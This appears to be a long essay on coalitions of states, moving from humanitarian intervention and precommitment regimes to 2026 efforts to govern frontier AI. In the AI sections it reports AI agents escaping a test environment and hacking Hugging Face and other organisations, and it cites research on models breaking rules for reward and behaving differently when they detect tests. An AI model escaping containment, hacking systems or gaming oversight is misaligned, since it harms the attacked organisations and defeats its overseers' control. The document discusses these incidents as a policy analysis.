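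| Case | Lawful? | Legitimate? | Did the members have a duty to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Timor 1999 | Yes | Yes | Probably, since Indonesia had consented and the force could succeed |
| Kosovo 1999 | No, on most lawyers' view | Disputed | Only if lawful means had failed and bombing was likely to help |
| Iraq 2003 | No, on most lawyers' view | No | No, since there was no mass killing under way for the invasion to stop |
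| Rwanda 1994, if states had gone in without the Council | No | Probably | Yes, if they could have saved many people at a bearable burden |

An independent commission led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone and the Swedish politician Carl Tham concluded in 2000 that the Kosovo campaign was illegal but legitimate. Even when a coalition is lawful, a particular state may have no duty to join it, because Security Council authorisation permits force but leaves each government to decide whether it can bear the burden.

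Erskine separates a coalition's legal authority from its members' duties, and she seems right that a duty can exist where the law forbids the act. A hiker who finds a child freezing outside a locked cabin should break in, even if property law forbids it. The law still matters morally, and there are much stronger reasons to respect the ban on force than to respect a locked door. The ban protects weak states from strong ones, and each breach makes the next easier to excuse. A coalition therefore has a duty to break the ban only if the rescue would do enough good to outweigh both the deaths it causes and the damage to the ban, and only if no lawful alternative would work.

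The ban can also remove the duty indirectly, if neighbouring states refuse passage to an unauthorised force and so make the rescue impossible.

Much of what Erskine asks of states is lawful. Governments can meet, share intelligence, plan a mission and offer troops on condition that the Council approves. But the Charter forbids threats of force as well as its use, so even an ultimatum may be a breach. A government that, for good moral reasons, goes ahead without approval should be prepared to defend itself in public, much as people who openly break a law they think unjust accept a trial.

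### Rules written in advance

Erskine responds to the fear of abuse by calling for openness about coalitions. She argues that as long as governments pretend that the "international community" or a deadlocked UN will act, coalitions will form anyway, without agreement on when they should. If governments admit that coalitions are sometimes necessary, they can set explicit guidelines on when they are really required, though she does not write the guidelines herself.

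Guidelines on when to intervene would not stop a determined government, but they would make its claims easier to test. A rule that mass killing must be under way or imminent would have excluded the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Someone still has to decide whether the rule applies, and if the coalition decides, it is judging its own case.

Erskine refers readers to a detailed answer that the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane gave in 2011. They hold that the Security Council is a legitimate body for decisions about force but has no moral monopoly on them. In their view, it has repeatedly failed to protect people from atrocity and stands in the way of others who might, and the veto makes reform unlikely. They conclude that states may try to build something better if it has a reasonable chance of working and the risks are low. They considered a coalition of democracies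 but were sceptical, partly because Russia and China would see it as a hostile alliance and because democratic leaders answer to their own voters, not to the people in whose country they fight.

Their preferred alternative is a precommitment regime, a contract that a fragile democracy signs before it is in trouble. It works as follows.

1. An elected government chooses a group of democratic states as guarantors and authorises them to enter its territory in defined emergencies. It signs on behalf of its people.
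2. The contract defines the emergencies. They include massive human rights violations after the government has lost control and, if the parties wish, a violent coup. A slow drift towards authoritarian rule does not count, because outsiders could not judge it reliably.
3. The contract names the guarantors that would go in, and commits them to helping the country keep order so that they may never have to.
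4. The parties report the contract to the Security Council, which can cancel it at any time by nine votes out of fifteen, with no veto.
5. If an emergency occurs, the Council may act itself. If it fails to authorise action, the guarantors may intervene.
6. The guarantors must discuss the alternatives beforehand and answer doubters. Afterwards they must give an independent body free access to the country to judge what they did.
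7. A legitimate government can withdraw whenever it likes, but people who have seized power by force cannot.

Ordinarily, one permanent member of the Security Council can veto a rescue. Under a precommitment contract, the rescue is allowed unless nine members vote to cancel it, so a permanent member that objects needs eight others to vote with it.

Buchanan and Keohane rely on the rule that the veto does not apply to procedural votes, but the great powers declared in 1945 that it does apply to the prior question of whether a matter is procedural. A permanent member that was itself a guarantor might use that veto to keep its contract in force against the wishes of the rest of the Council, even if it was abusing an arrangement meant to protect rescues from a hostile veto.

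The contract gives weak states some defence against regional powers, since a country that fears its neighbour can choose guarantors from elsewhere. This matters because some of the West African troops sent to Sierra Leone and Liberia in the 1990s looted. But Buchanan and Keohane also suggest that other states could make signing a condition of recognising a new country or admitting it to a trade agreement. A strong neighbour could set the same conditions to have itself named as guarantor, and the small country's consent would then mean much less.

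An earlier proposal, the Larreta Doctrine, ran into a similar problem. This Uruguayan plan of 1945 called for the American republics to defend democracy and human rights together. According to Long and Friedman's archival study, *The Promise of Precommitment in Democracy and Human Rights*, the doctrine's author recognised that the burden of enforcement would fall mainly on the United States, which had a long history of intervening in the region. The plan therefore had to both include and restrain the United States. Long and Friedman call the doctrine a hopeful, forgotten failure.

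Guarantors may also fail to act. Buchanan and Keohane accept this, but hope that a public promise would make failing to act more embarrassing. ECOWAS, West Africa's regional organisation, does not have contracts of this kind, but it has rules against unconstitutional seizures of power, and its record is mixed. In 2017 it sent troops into the Gambia when the president refused to leave after losing an election, and he went into exile within days. In 2023 it threatened force against the officers who had overthrown Niger's elected president, but did not carry out the threat.

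The biggest limitation is that the contracts would have covered few populations in Erskine's hard cases. Neither Qaddafi's government nor Syria's was a democracy, and no government that plans to kill its own people will invite foreign troops to stop it. The contracts would help most against coups. Buchanan and Keohane count 67 constitutional changes of leadership in Africa between 1960 and 2005, and say that between 21 and 31 per cent of them, or roughly 14 to 21 cases, led to an attempted military coup within four years. *A Response to "Precommitment Regimes for Intervention"* (2011), in Ethics & International Affairs, notes that the responsibility to protect proposes no legal reform and so remains subject to the veto. The contracts would not change that for populations whose own government is the attacker.

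Some of the rules could still be useful without a contract. A coalition could ask the Council first, warn it before acting without it, answer questions from governments that oppose the war, and let independent investigators in afterwards. Governments planning a conquest would find the investigators hardest to accept. Investigators could also have required NATO members to say whose aircraft hit which targets in Libya.

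### The permanent organisations

Governments have practical reasons to prefer temporary groups. *Ad hoc crisis response and international organisations*, the outline of a research project, mentions flexibility, avoiding bureaucratic delay and not setting precedents for future crises. John Karlsrud, who leads the project, writes in NUPI's *Ad hoc coalitions are increasingly charged to tackle international crises* that Norway keeps praising multilateral cooperation but tends to choose quicker and more flexible tools in an emergency. The point about precedents is a problem for Erskine because guidelines create precedents, and a government that likes coalitions because they commit it to nothing afterwards will be slow to sign any.

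Karlsrud and Brosig, in *How Ad Hoc Coalitions Deinstitutionalize International Institutions*, study the Multinational Joint Task Force, through which countries around Lake Chad fight the jihadist group Boko Haram. They worry that coalitions now operate alongside regional organisations instead of inside them, which weakens the settled practices that hold those organisations together. Karlsrud, Hofmann and Reykers, in *Is liberal internationalism worth saving?*, credit coalitions with avoiding gridlock, but point to lighter rules on human rights and money, a patchy long-term record and a more fragmented response to conflict. *Integrating ad hoc Coalitions in International Conflict Management* adds a loss of institutional memory. If a different group of armies handles each crisis, the next group may not know, for example, which local commander broke the last truce.

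Coalitions may also be partly a result of the UN's weakness. Karlsrud and Reykers, in *Leveraging Ad Hoc Coalitions for More Effective UN Peace Operations*, a paper for the UN's current review of its operations, expect coalitions to become more prominent at a time of major power conflict and American cuts to UN funding. To show that coalitions take resources from the UN, one would need evidence that governments would otherwise have given it the same troops and money. They plausibly would have for routine peacekeeping, but not when a veto has stopped the UN from launching any mission. Some coalitions may also support formal bodies. According to the summary of *Coalitions of the willing and international law*, international organisations work ever more closely with coalitions, and some coalitions turn into "durable efforts".

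Erskine does not defend coalitions as a good substitute for the UN. They may be faster, but they lack a permanent organisation's means of gathering and processing information, and they cannot coordinate their members' roles or learn from failure as well. Their members can learn separately, through army records and parliamentary inquiries. But if a convoy was lost because two armies misunderstood each other, each country's inquiry may find that its own officers followed their orders, and nobody will fix the misunderstanding.

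For these reasons Erskine attaches lasting duties to the emergency one. Held's three passers-by should free the man under the collapsed building, but they should also see that builders put up safe buildings and that the town has a reliable ambulance service. Likewise, states that join a coalition must still work to prevent atrocities and create, strengthen or reform organisations able to respond to them. Erskine assigns this last obligation to individuals as well as institutions.

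Emergencies can't wait for UN reform, which has no deadline. If volunteers put out every fire in a village, the council may never pay for a fire station, but it would be wrong for them to let a house burn to put pressure on the council. They can instead report to the council after each fire and keep asking for the money. A coalition can likewise pass its records to the UN and agree a date for handing over to a UN mission, as the force in East Timor did in February 2000.

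The veto limits this duty too, because an amendment to the Charter takes effect only if all five permanent members ratify it. Other states can at most have a duty to press for one. They have put a little pressure on the five. In 2009 Ban Ki-moon urged the five not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and 35 states supported him. Since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate after each veto. States can take other steps without anyone's permission, such as paying their UN contributions on time and training troops for its missions. A government that neglects these steps and then joins a coalition because the UN is too weak has contributed to that weakness.

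## Which groups of states are trying to govern advanced AI together?

Governments have also begun to form loose groups to deal with advanced AI, where no standing international body has the power to act. Several incidents in 2026 made the matter urgent. In July OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, said that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, Anthropic and Meta, two other American developers, disclosed that their models had also hacked other organisations during tests.

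The diplomacy that followed mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. American and Chinese companies build most of them, so most governments asking for rules do not host the companies they want to regulate.

### The Finnish and Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal for control of frontier AI. News outlets disagreed about how many countries had joined. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), lists 22 names, including Finland's president and prime minister and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. The list therefore covers 20 states, the figure that Stubb's office also gives in its Finnish-language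 release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, gives 21, probably by leaving out the Commission and counting Finland twice.

The leaders make three requests.

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols. These include mandatory tests before release and evaluation by independent experts who have enough access to judge the risks.
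2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and see that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call governments together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Such a threshold might be a level of hacking skill beyond which a model needs stricter controls.

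Only the second request would require much of the signatories themselves. They set no date for another meeting and created no secretariat. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, the call is not binding, does not create an agency and does not specify the thresholds.

Støre compared the institution he has in mind to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison is ambitious, because the agency has inspectors and a board of governors that can vote to report a state to the Security Council. It was also slow to set up. President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, and it began work in 1957. Its inspectors have always had much less access to the states that already had nuclear weapons, and the United States and China hold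 the equivalent position in AI.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on as before, and that the EU and the American government could enforce the laws they already have. He is right about the delay, but the leaders' first two requests do not depend on a treaty.

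Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, South Africa, Singapore, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed at the launch. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the initiative the same day.

### Paris, Britain and Canada

Separately, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, many by video, and the meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It goes further than the September text because companies signed it too. Governments, researchers and developers promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to install ways to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. Governments promised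 confidential channels for whistleblowers.

Sources disagree on which states signed the Paris declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The Dutch list may record attendance rather than signatures, because its nine states are exactly those whose leaders attended, according to the French communiqué reported in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The three additional states could also have signed overnight, since the text stayed open. But Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, still counted six on the evening of 10 November, so six is the safer figure.

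The wording also varies, as the versions on the Dutch site and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list verification among the urgent priorities, while the Canadian version omits it. The Canadian government may simply have posted an earlier draft, but a group with its own office would have one text and one list of members.

If the count of six states is right, Macron's meeting added only one to the September group, because the other five had already signed the Finnish and Norwegian call. The main addition was companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI, though Google and Meta did not sign. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, took part without signing, and China did not sign either.

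The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak. It sets no shared limits on risk, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that it has no timetable or sanctions. The signatories also retreated from September's language on an international body, agreeing only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". In *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the Canadian technology outlet BetaKit questioned how effective the promises could be without the two countries that lead the field.

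Britain has been more willing to host talks than to sign statements. It did not join the September call, though that same week Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. At the Paris meeting he offered the expertise of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Three days later Britain and Norway signed a statement of intent under which the institute and its counterpart, AI Norway, will share testing methods and what they know about risks. The statement, published by the Cabinet Office as *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), creates no legal rights or obligations.

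The G20 appeals to Burnham because the United States, China and India are all members. But it works by consensus, so any of the three could weaken an agreement.

Canada has preferred to work in smaller groups. In February 2026 it launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance with Germany to reduce reliance on outside technology providers, and AI Governance Tracker reports that Finland may join. In the Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026), Canadian and Norwegian ministers described their countries as like-minded partners and appealed to democratic principles, the rule of law and human rights. In October Canada called for like-minded states to form coalitions on AI. Applying those principles strictly would exclude some governments that signed in September, such as Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. Like-minded states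 should find it easier to agree on rules, but others can more easily dismiss a rule as a club's if only democracies support it.

### The technical network, the UN and the great powers

Some of the work proposed in the two calls had already started at a lower level. In November 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada, France, Australia, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya and the EU founded a network of their AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are technical bodies that compare methods and test models together. The network does not give orders to governments or companies. The Paris signatories want to use it to make test results comparable and accessible to more countries.

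In 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue is open to all member states. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, and they assess evidence but do not prescribe policy. The panel released its first thematic brief on the day of the Finnish and Norwegian launch, and Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) quotes Guterres urging experts from the leading developers and the safety institutes to engage with it.

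At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in the city. He presented it partly as a way of sharing AI with developing countries. This addresses a worry the September signatories also mention, that control of AI could widen the gap between countries that have it and those that don't.

US and Chinese officials also met on 20 September and pledged further talks on AI safety. After President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping that week, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel is a modest step, but it is the only arrangement described here between the two states that host most of the leading developers.

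The United States also leads Pax Silica, an initiative to protect the technologies, energy and transport that advanced AI needs. On 15 November ten states signed a declaration under the initiative, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026): the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The group expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to follow within days. Its purpose is economic security, but it is included here because its members include states that could otherwise use their place in the supply chain to press for safety rules.

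### Which of them can decide, and which can act?

Erskine's two tests help sort these groups. One is whether the group can commit itself to a policy that some members reject. The other is whether its members have compatible goals and can plan together well enough to act jointly and deliberately.

| Grouping | Who is in it | Can it decide as a group? | Can its members plan and act together? |
|---|---|---|---|
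| Call for Control | 20 states and the European Commission | No | Not yet, since they have no regular meeting |
| Paris Call | Six states, perhaps nine, with companies and research groups | No | Partly, on testing and incident reports |
| Network of AI institutes | Technical bodies from the EU and nine countries at its founding | No | Yes, on testing methods |
| UN panel and dialogue | 40 experts; all UN members | The panel can, about its own reports; the dialogue cannot | They can discuss, but hardly act |
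| World AI Cooperation Organization | China's proposal | Depends on its charter | Too early to say |
| US–China dialogue | Two states | No, either can walk away | Yes, on narrow matters that worry both |
| Pax Silica | Ten states, with others expected | No | Probably, through its working groups |

No informal group in the table passes the first test, as Erskine's account predicts, so if the Paris promises come to nothing, the blame will fall on particular governments and companies. The closest to an exception is one of the participants, the EU. It can pass laws by qualified majority, which takes 55 per cent of the member states with 65 per cent of the population, and those laws bind the states that voted against them. Von der Leyen signed the September call on behalf of an institution that can enforce rules itself and can be at fault for not enforcing them.

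The second test is harder to apply, because a group can sign a statement without being able to do more. The September signatories clearly want similar things, and they negotiated a text that Kenya and Germany could both accept. But agreeing on a statement takes much less coordination than deciding which tests a model must pass and what happens if it fails. The network of institutes does better because its task is narrow and its staff do the same kind of work. Its members can also test a model together without settling the political question of who should govern AI.

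The American and Chinese governments need very little common ground to meet the test. Like the members of the 1990 coalition against Iraq, they can distrust each other and still share one aim. They could agree to warn each other when an AI agent escapes, since each has networks it does not want attacked. Agreeing to slow development would require far more trust.

The groups in the table have overlapping members. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the September call and the Pax Silica declaration, and Germany and the Netherlands were expected to be in both. A government might use one membership to strengthen the other, for example by raising incident reports in a Pax Silica working group. But its promises to Washington about supplies might also leave it less free to press Washington about safety.

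### What the others could do without the United States and China

States that host few or no leading developers can still influence them by setting conditions for selling to their citizens, testing models, collecting reports of what goes wrong, and controlling things that developers need to buy.

**Market access.** A company that wants customers in a country has to accept that country's rules, and several countries acting together can demand more than one country can alone. Suppose independent testing would cost a developer $1 billion a year, and each of five middle-sized countries brings it $400 million a year in profit. If one country requires the tests, the developer is better off leaving, because it gives up $400 million and saves $1 billion. If all five require them, leaving would cost it $2 billion, so it stays and pays for the tests. The countries need common standards so that one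 set of tests satisfies all five. If each required a different set costing $1 billion a year, the developer would leave all five.

The EU already has this kind of power. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover and, as a last resort, order a model off the European market. Spielkamp complains that the authorities don't enforce existing laws strongly enough, and he would add prison sentences for executives.

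There are two serious doubts about using market access as leverage. The first is that sales rules apply to a model only when the company offers it for sale, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. A government could make market access depend on how a developer behaves before release, as the Paris promise about shutting models down during training suggests, but it would then need a way to check what happens inside a laboratory in California.

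The second doubt is that the threat can work in the other direction. The European AI Forum, an industry group that campaigns for home-grown European AI, says in a press release that the American government used national security powers to make Anthropic suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The group has an interest in making dependence sound alarming. But if Washington can cut off foreign customers by directive, a foreign government that threatens to bar an American model is threatening its own citizens with a loss that Washington might impose anyway. The threat is more believable when those citizens have a decent alternative, so Canada's attempts to build capacity with Germany and Finland may matter for safety rules even though ministers present them as industrial policy.

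**Evaluation.** These states can already contribute by testing models. Britain's AI safety institute and its American counterpart tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in 2024, and Japan, Singapore and Canada have institutes too. Governments that could never afford to build a frontier model can use independent test results, rather than the company's word, to decide whether to allow one in hospitals or banks.

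The institutes could achieve more by dividing the work. If seven of them ran the same hacking tests, the developer would face seven requests and the governments would learn little more than from one. If one tested for hacking and another for help with biological weapons, and they trusted each other's results, each would learn more at the same expense. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange on risk assessment after the Paris meeting but stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. The institutes could still divide the testing, since governments can share results and disagree about how to respond.

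The weakness of this approach is that an outside institute can test a model before release only if the developer lets it in. In Paris the companies promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves much of the decision to them. Google and Meta did not promise even that. States without developers could make access a condition of sale, so this approach works best combined with the first.

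When an AI agent breaks into a company's network, the victim has evidence of the attack even if the developer discloses nothing. A government can therefore collect reports from its own hospitals, banks and firms without anybody's permission. If Norway, Kenya and Singapore each see one odd intrusion, each may miss the pattern, but by sharing reports they might notice that the same kind of agent was responsible. Sharing them requires little beyond a common form and a secure channel.

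Both calls include a request for shared reporting, but neither sets up a system for it. The Paris signatories recognised the value of a common way of classifying incidents and of early signals that serious harm may follow. The reports would still miss anything that stays on a developer's computers, which may include the most important warnings. Whistleblowers could fill part of that gap if governments keep their promise to protect them, but Norwegian law would not protect the job of an employee in San Francisco who reports to a channel in Oslo.

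Advanced chips depend on a few suppliers outside the United States and China. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and some of the optics come from Germany. South Korean firms make most of the specialised memory that AI chips use, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all the leading designs. In principle, these places could refuse to supply developers that reject outside testing.

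In practice this is the least usable of the four. Among those suppliers, only the Dutch and the Germans signed the September call. Blocking new machines would not affect chips already installed, and it would hurt chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea long before it affected laboratories in the United States. ASML's machines also contain American parts, which gives the United States a say over where they are exported. So far, Dutch restrictions on ASML's exports have served American policy towards China. Pax Silica would strengthen that pattern by drawing the suppliers into a group led by the United States.

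A small supplier could still use its position to bargain. The Dutch and German governments might, for example, offer closer cooperation on supplies in return for American participation in the incident-reporting network. They would have more leverage before signing the declaration, which Anews expected them to do in late November.

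## Do states have a duty to form a coalition to govern AI development?

Governments chose whether to sign the Finnish and Norwegian call or the Paris declaration. If Erskine's argument about rescue also holds for advanced AI, they were less free to choose than they may have thought. Erskine has extended the argument to pandemics and climate change, but neither she nor anyone else seems to have applied it to AI development, so applying it here is an inference from her premises.

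Coeckelbergh (2024) makes a broader moral case in *The case for global governance of AI*, arguing that we have a moral responsibility to deal with AI's global risks and ensure that it benefits all of humanity. Like Ban Ki-moon's appeal to the international community, this leaves open who must act, because "we" does not refer to a body that can sign a treaty or inspect a laboratory. Erskine's argument, if it works for AI, would assign duties to particular states.

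### Who is responsible for what an AI system does?

In 2024 Erskine argued that a machine would be a moral agent only if it could evaluate and revise the instructions it was built with, and act for reasons of its own. No existing system could do this, so she classed them as tools and left responsibility with the people and institutions that use them. She worried most about soldiers and governments who treat a machine's advice as a decision and then feel less responsible for the result.

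One of her examples was the Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret that finds targets by itself but needs a person's permission to fire. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 acted with far more independence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite that incident as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, the signal developers use to train them. Such behavior is worrying, but it probably doesn't meet Erskine's test, since a system that breaks a rule to earn more reward is still pursuing an aim its training gave it. Even if a future system met the test, the company that built it would still have to answer for building it.

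In 2024, Erskine counted most states and transnational corporations as moral agents but again excluded coalitions of the willing, along with the G7 and the G20. She added that states arguably have a responsibility to persuade others not to start wars of aggression. This is a useful precedent because governing AI development largely means getting others to hold back.

Applied to AI, her argument for a duty to form a coalition would need five premises:

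1. Advanced AI poses a grave danger.
2. No formal body can or will deal with it.
3. No state can deal with it alone.
4. Several states could deal with it together.
5. The cost to each would be acceptable.

### How grave is the danger, and how certain?

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race between the United States and China to build AI far more capable than people. Either country may lose the race to the other, the fear of losing may start a war, or people may lose control of the technology. The third danger arises because developers train AI by rewarding the behaviour they want. Many different goals could produce that behaviour, so a system that behaves well in training may behave differently afterwards. The most capable systems can often detect tests, and sometimes behave differently during them. A very powerful system could do great harm without hating anyone, for example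 by using up resources that people need.

Many researchers take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously. In a 2023 survey, 38 per cent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task. But a survey of opinions is weak evidence about an event that has never happened. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that viruses were once hard to conceive of too, and that this did not make them improbable. They are right, but this shows only that the danger is possible. Erskine herself thinks that fears about future systems draw attention away from the more immediate danger of people handing their judgement to existing systems.

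In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, even though they accept that scientists dispute whether the risk exists. They base this duty on the human right to life and the precautionary principle. Under the version of the principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage may be serious or irreversible.

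The legal conclusion is open to doubt. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised the precautionary principle as general or customary law, and some lawyers confine it to the environment. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the principle, taken literally, forbids everything, since regulation and inaction both carry risks. The moral version is easier to defend if governments match their response to the strength of the evidence. A disputed risk of extinction justifies funding research into that risk, even if it may not justify closing down an industry.

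States that wait for certainty before cooperating on AI can lose the chance to bargain, because once one side has won, it has no reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that the United States and China could agree now that whoever builds superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources is worth more to a government than a 20 per cent chance of having all of it, because the gamble leaves it with nothing four times out of five. The uncertainty that makes governments hesitate therefore also gives both of them a reason to strike a bargain, although each would need some assurance that the winner would keep its word.

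### Formal bodies, and the trouble with waiting for a crisis

The UN, the OECD, the G20 and several regional bodies have worked on AI, but Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) find in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the think tank Chatham House, that none has made substantial progress on governing it globally. Most cannot enforce anything, and most lack the technical staff to keep up. The United States sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China will not give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods.

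Some writers do not see the lack of a strong central body as a failure. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* recommends widening the existing network of forums instead of consolidating it, and giving poorer countries a stronger role in the bodies that write technical standards. Such a network can spread good practice, but it is much less useful against a developer that refuses to stop, because none of its forums could order the developer to do so.

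Erskine preferred an informal group because people were being killed and states would take too long to build an organisation. Whether states have time to build one for AI depends on how soon advanced AI arrives, and forecasts differ by decades. The 2023 survey estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, but Rendall and colleagues note that estimates have fallen fast and that many people now expect it within ten years. The International Atomic Energy Agency went from a speech to a working body in less than four years, so if 2047 is right, governments have time to found something permanent. If the shorter forecasts are right, an informal group may be all they can set up in time. Since governments don't know which forecast to believe, they have reason to start with an informal group and use it to build the permanent body.

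Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that governments will do either without a crisis. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led governments to agree on nuclear safety rules, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led them to create the Financial Stability Board. Crises force governments to decide quickly and make it harder for opponents to block action, and governments respond best when institutions and expertise already exist. Wilkinson and colleagues do not want a crisis, but they urge governments to prepare for one.

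This advice is sound but has a serious gap. Druzin and colleagues warn that people may get only one chance to keep control of a superintelligent system, in which case the shock that brought governments together would come too late to help. A smaller accident could serve as a warning, but the hacking incidents of 2026 were such warnings, and the Finnish and Norwegian call and the Paris declaration that followed them were not binding. States therefore can't rely on a future crisis to bring them to agreement, even if one eventually does.

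### What one state could do alone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. In its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. On these estimates, no state can remove the danger by itself.

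A single state can still greatly reduce the risks of AI development. The United States hosts most of the leading developers and could regulate them without other states' agreement. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the United States should focus its efforts on domestic governance. It accepts that diplomacy is prudent, but predicts that the United States will be better able to use any brief opening for international cooperation if it already has effective rules at home.

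The argument is a good reason to start at home but a poor reason to delay talking to others, since a government can write domestic rules and negotiate at the same time, and the bargain that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe is available only while nobody knows who will lead. It also separates the duty to take part in a worldwide halt, which a state can have only once it has partners, from the duty to make its own companies test their models, which it can have without them.

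### Could a coalition succeed without the two leaders?

Scher and colleagues think that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in nearly every other country by offering security and access to AI, and by imposing sanctions where those offers failed. The two countries host most AI developers and have the influence to press others to join. The plan's weak point is whether they are willing to lead it. Wilkinson and colleagues find that both put national advantage ahead of cooperation, and President Trump has written, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

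Finland, Kenya and Canada could not halt the development of superintelligence on their own. If the duty to form a coalition depends on what the coalition could achieve, they have no duty to form one for that purpose, just as three unarmed neighbours have no duty to form one to defeat an army.

Even if the middle powers lack the capacity to govern AI development by themselves, each can have a duty to help with what they can do together, such as setting common conditions for selling AI in their markets, sharing test results and collecting incident reports. They can also try to change what the two leading states are willing to do. As in a rescue, the unwillingness of others excuses a state only if it would do its part if they agreed, and has told them so.

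Many governments would struggle to pass that test. Wilkinson and colleagues report that middle powers have become less keen on strict rules because they fear losing access to the technology, and that many poorer countries prioritise getting AI infrastructure from the United States or China. If a government seeks American data centres while regretting that Washington won't accept limits, it is not clear that it is willing to accept limits itself.

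### What would it cost?

The harm done by a halt depends heavily on how good the technology would have been. Suppose that advanced AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine, and that a halt lasts twenty years. The halt would then lead to 20 million deaths that AI would have prevented. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. Counting only these deaths, the halt is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points (20 million divided by 8 billion).

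Someone who puts the danger at 10 per cent and expects a halt in AI development to remove half of it expects a reduction of 5 percentage points, twenty times the 0.25 points needed to justify the halt. Someone who puts the danger at 0.1 per cent could not justify the halt even if it removed the danger entirely. Reasonable people hold both views, so a state can honestly deny that it has a duty to support a halt. It would find it much harder to deny a duty to support independent testing, which delays development very little and would help show which estimate is closer to the truth.

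Scher and colleagues list other drawbacks. Their agreement would give up the American lead, impose losses on industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, though they think the present course would create more. In a rescue, a few thousand soldiers face danger for strangers, whereas the people burdened by this agreement would also gain from the lower risk. Investors and workers in one industry would lose money, and patients everywhere might wait longer for treatments.

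### States that host the danger

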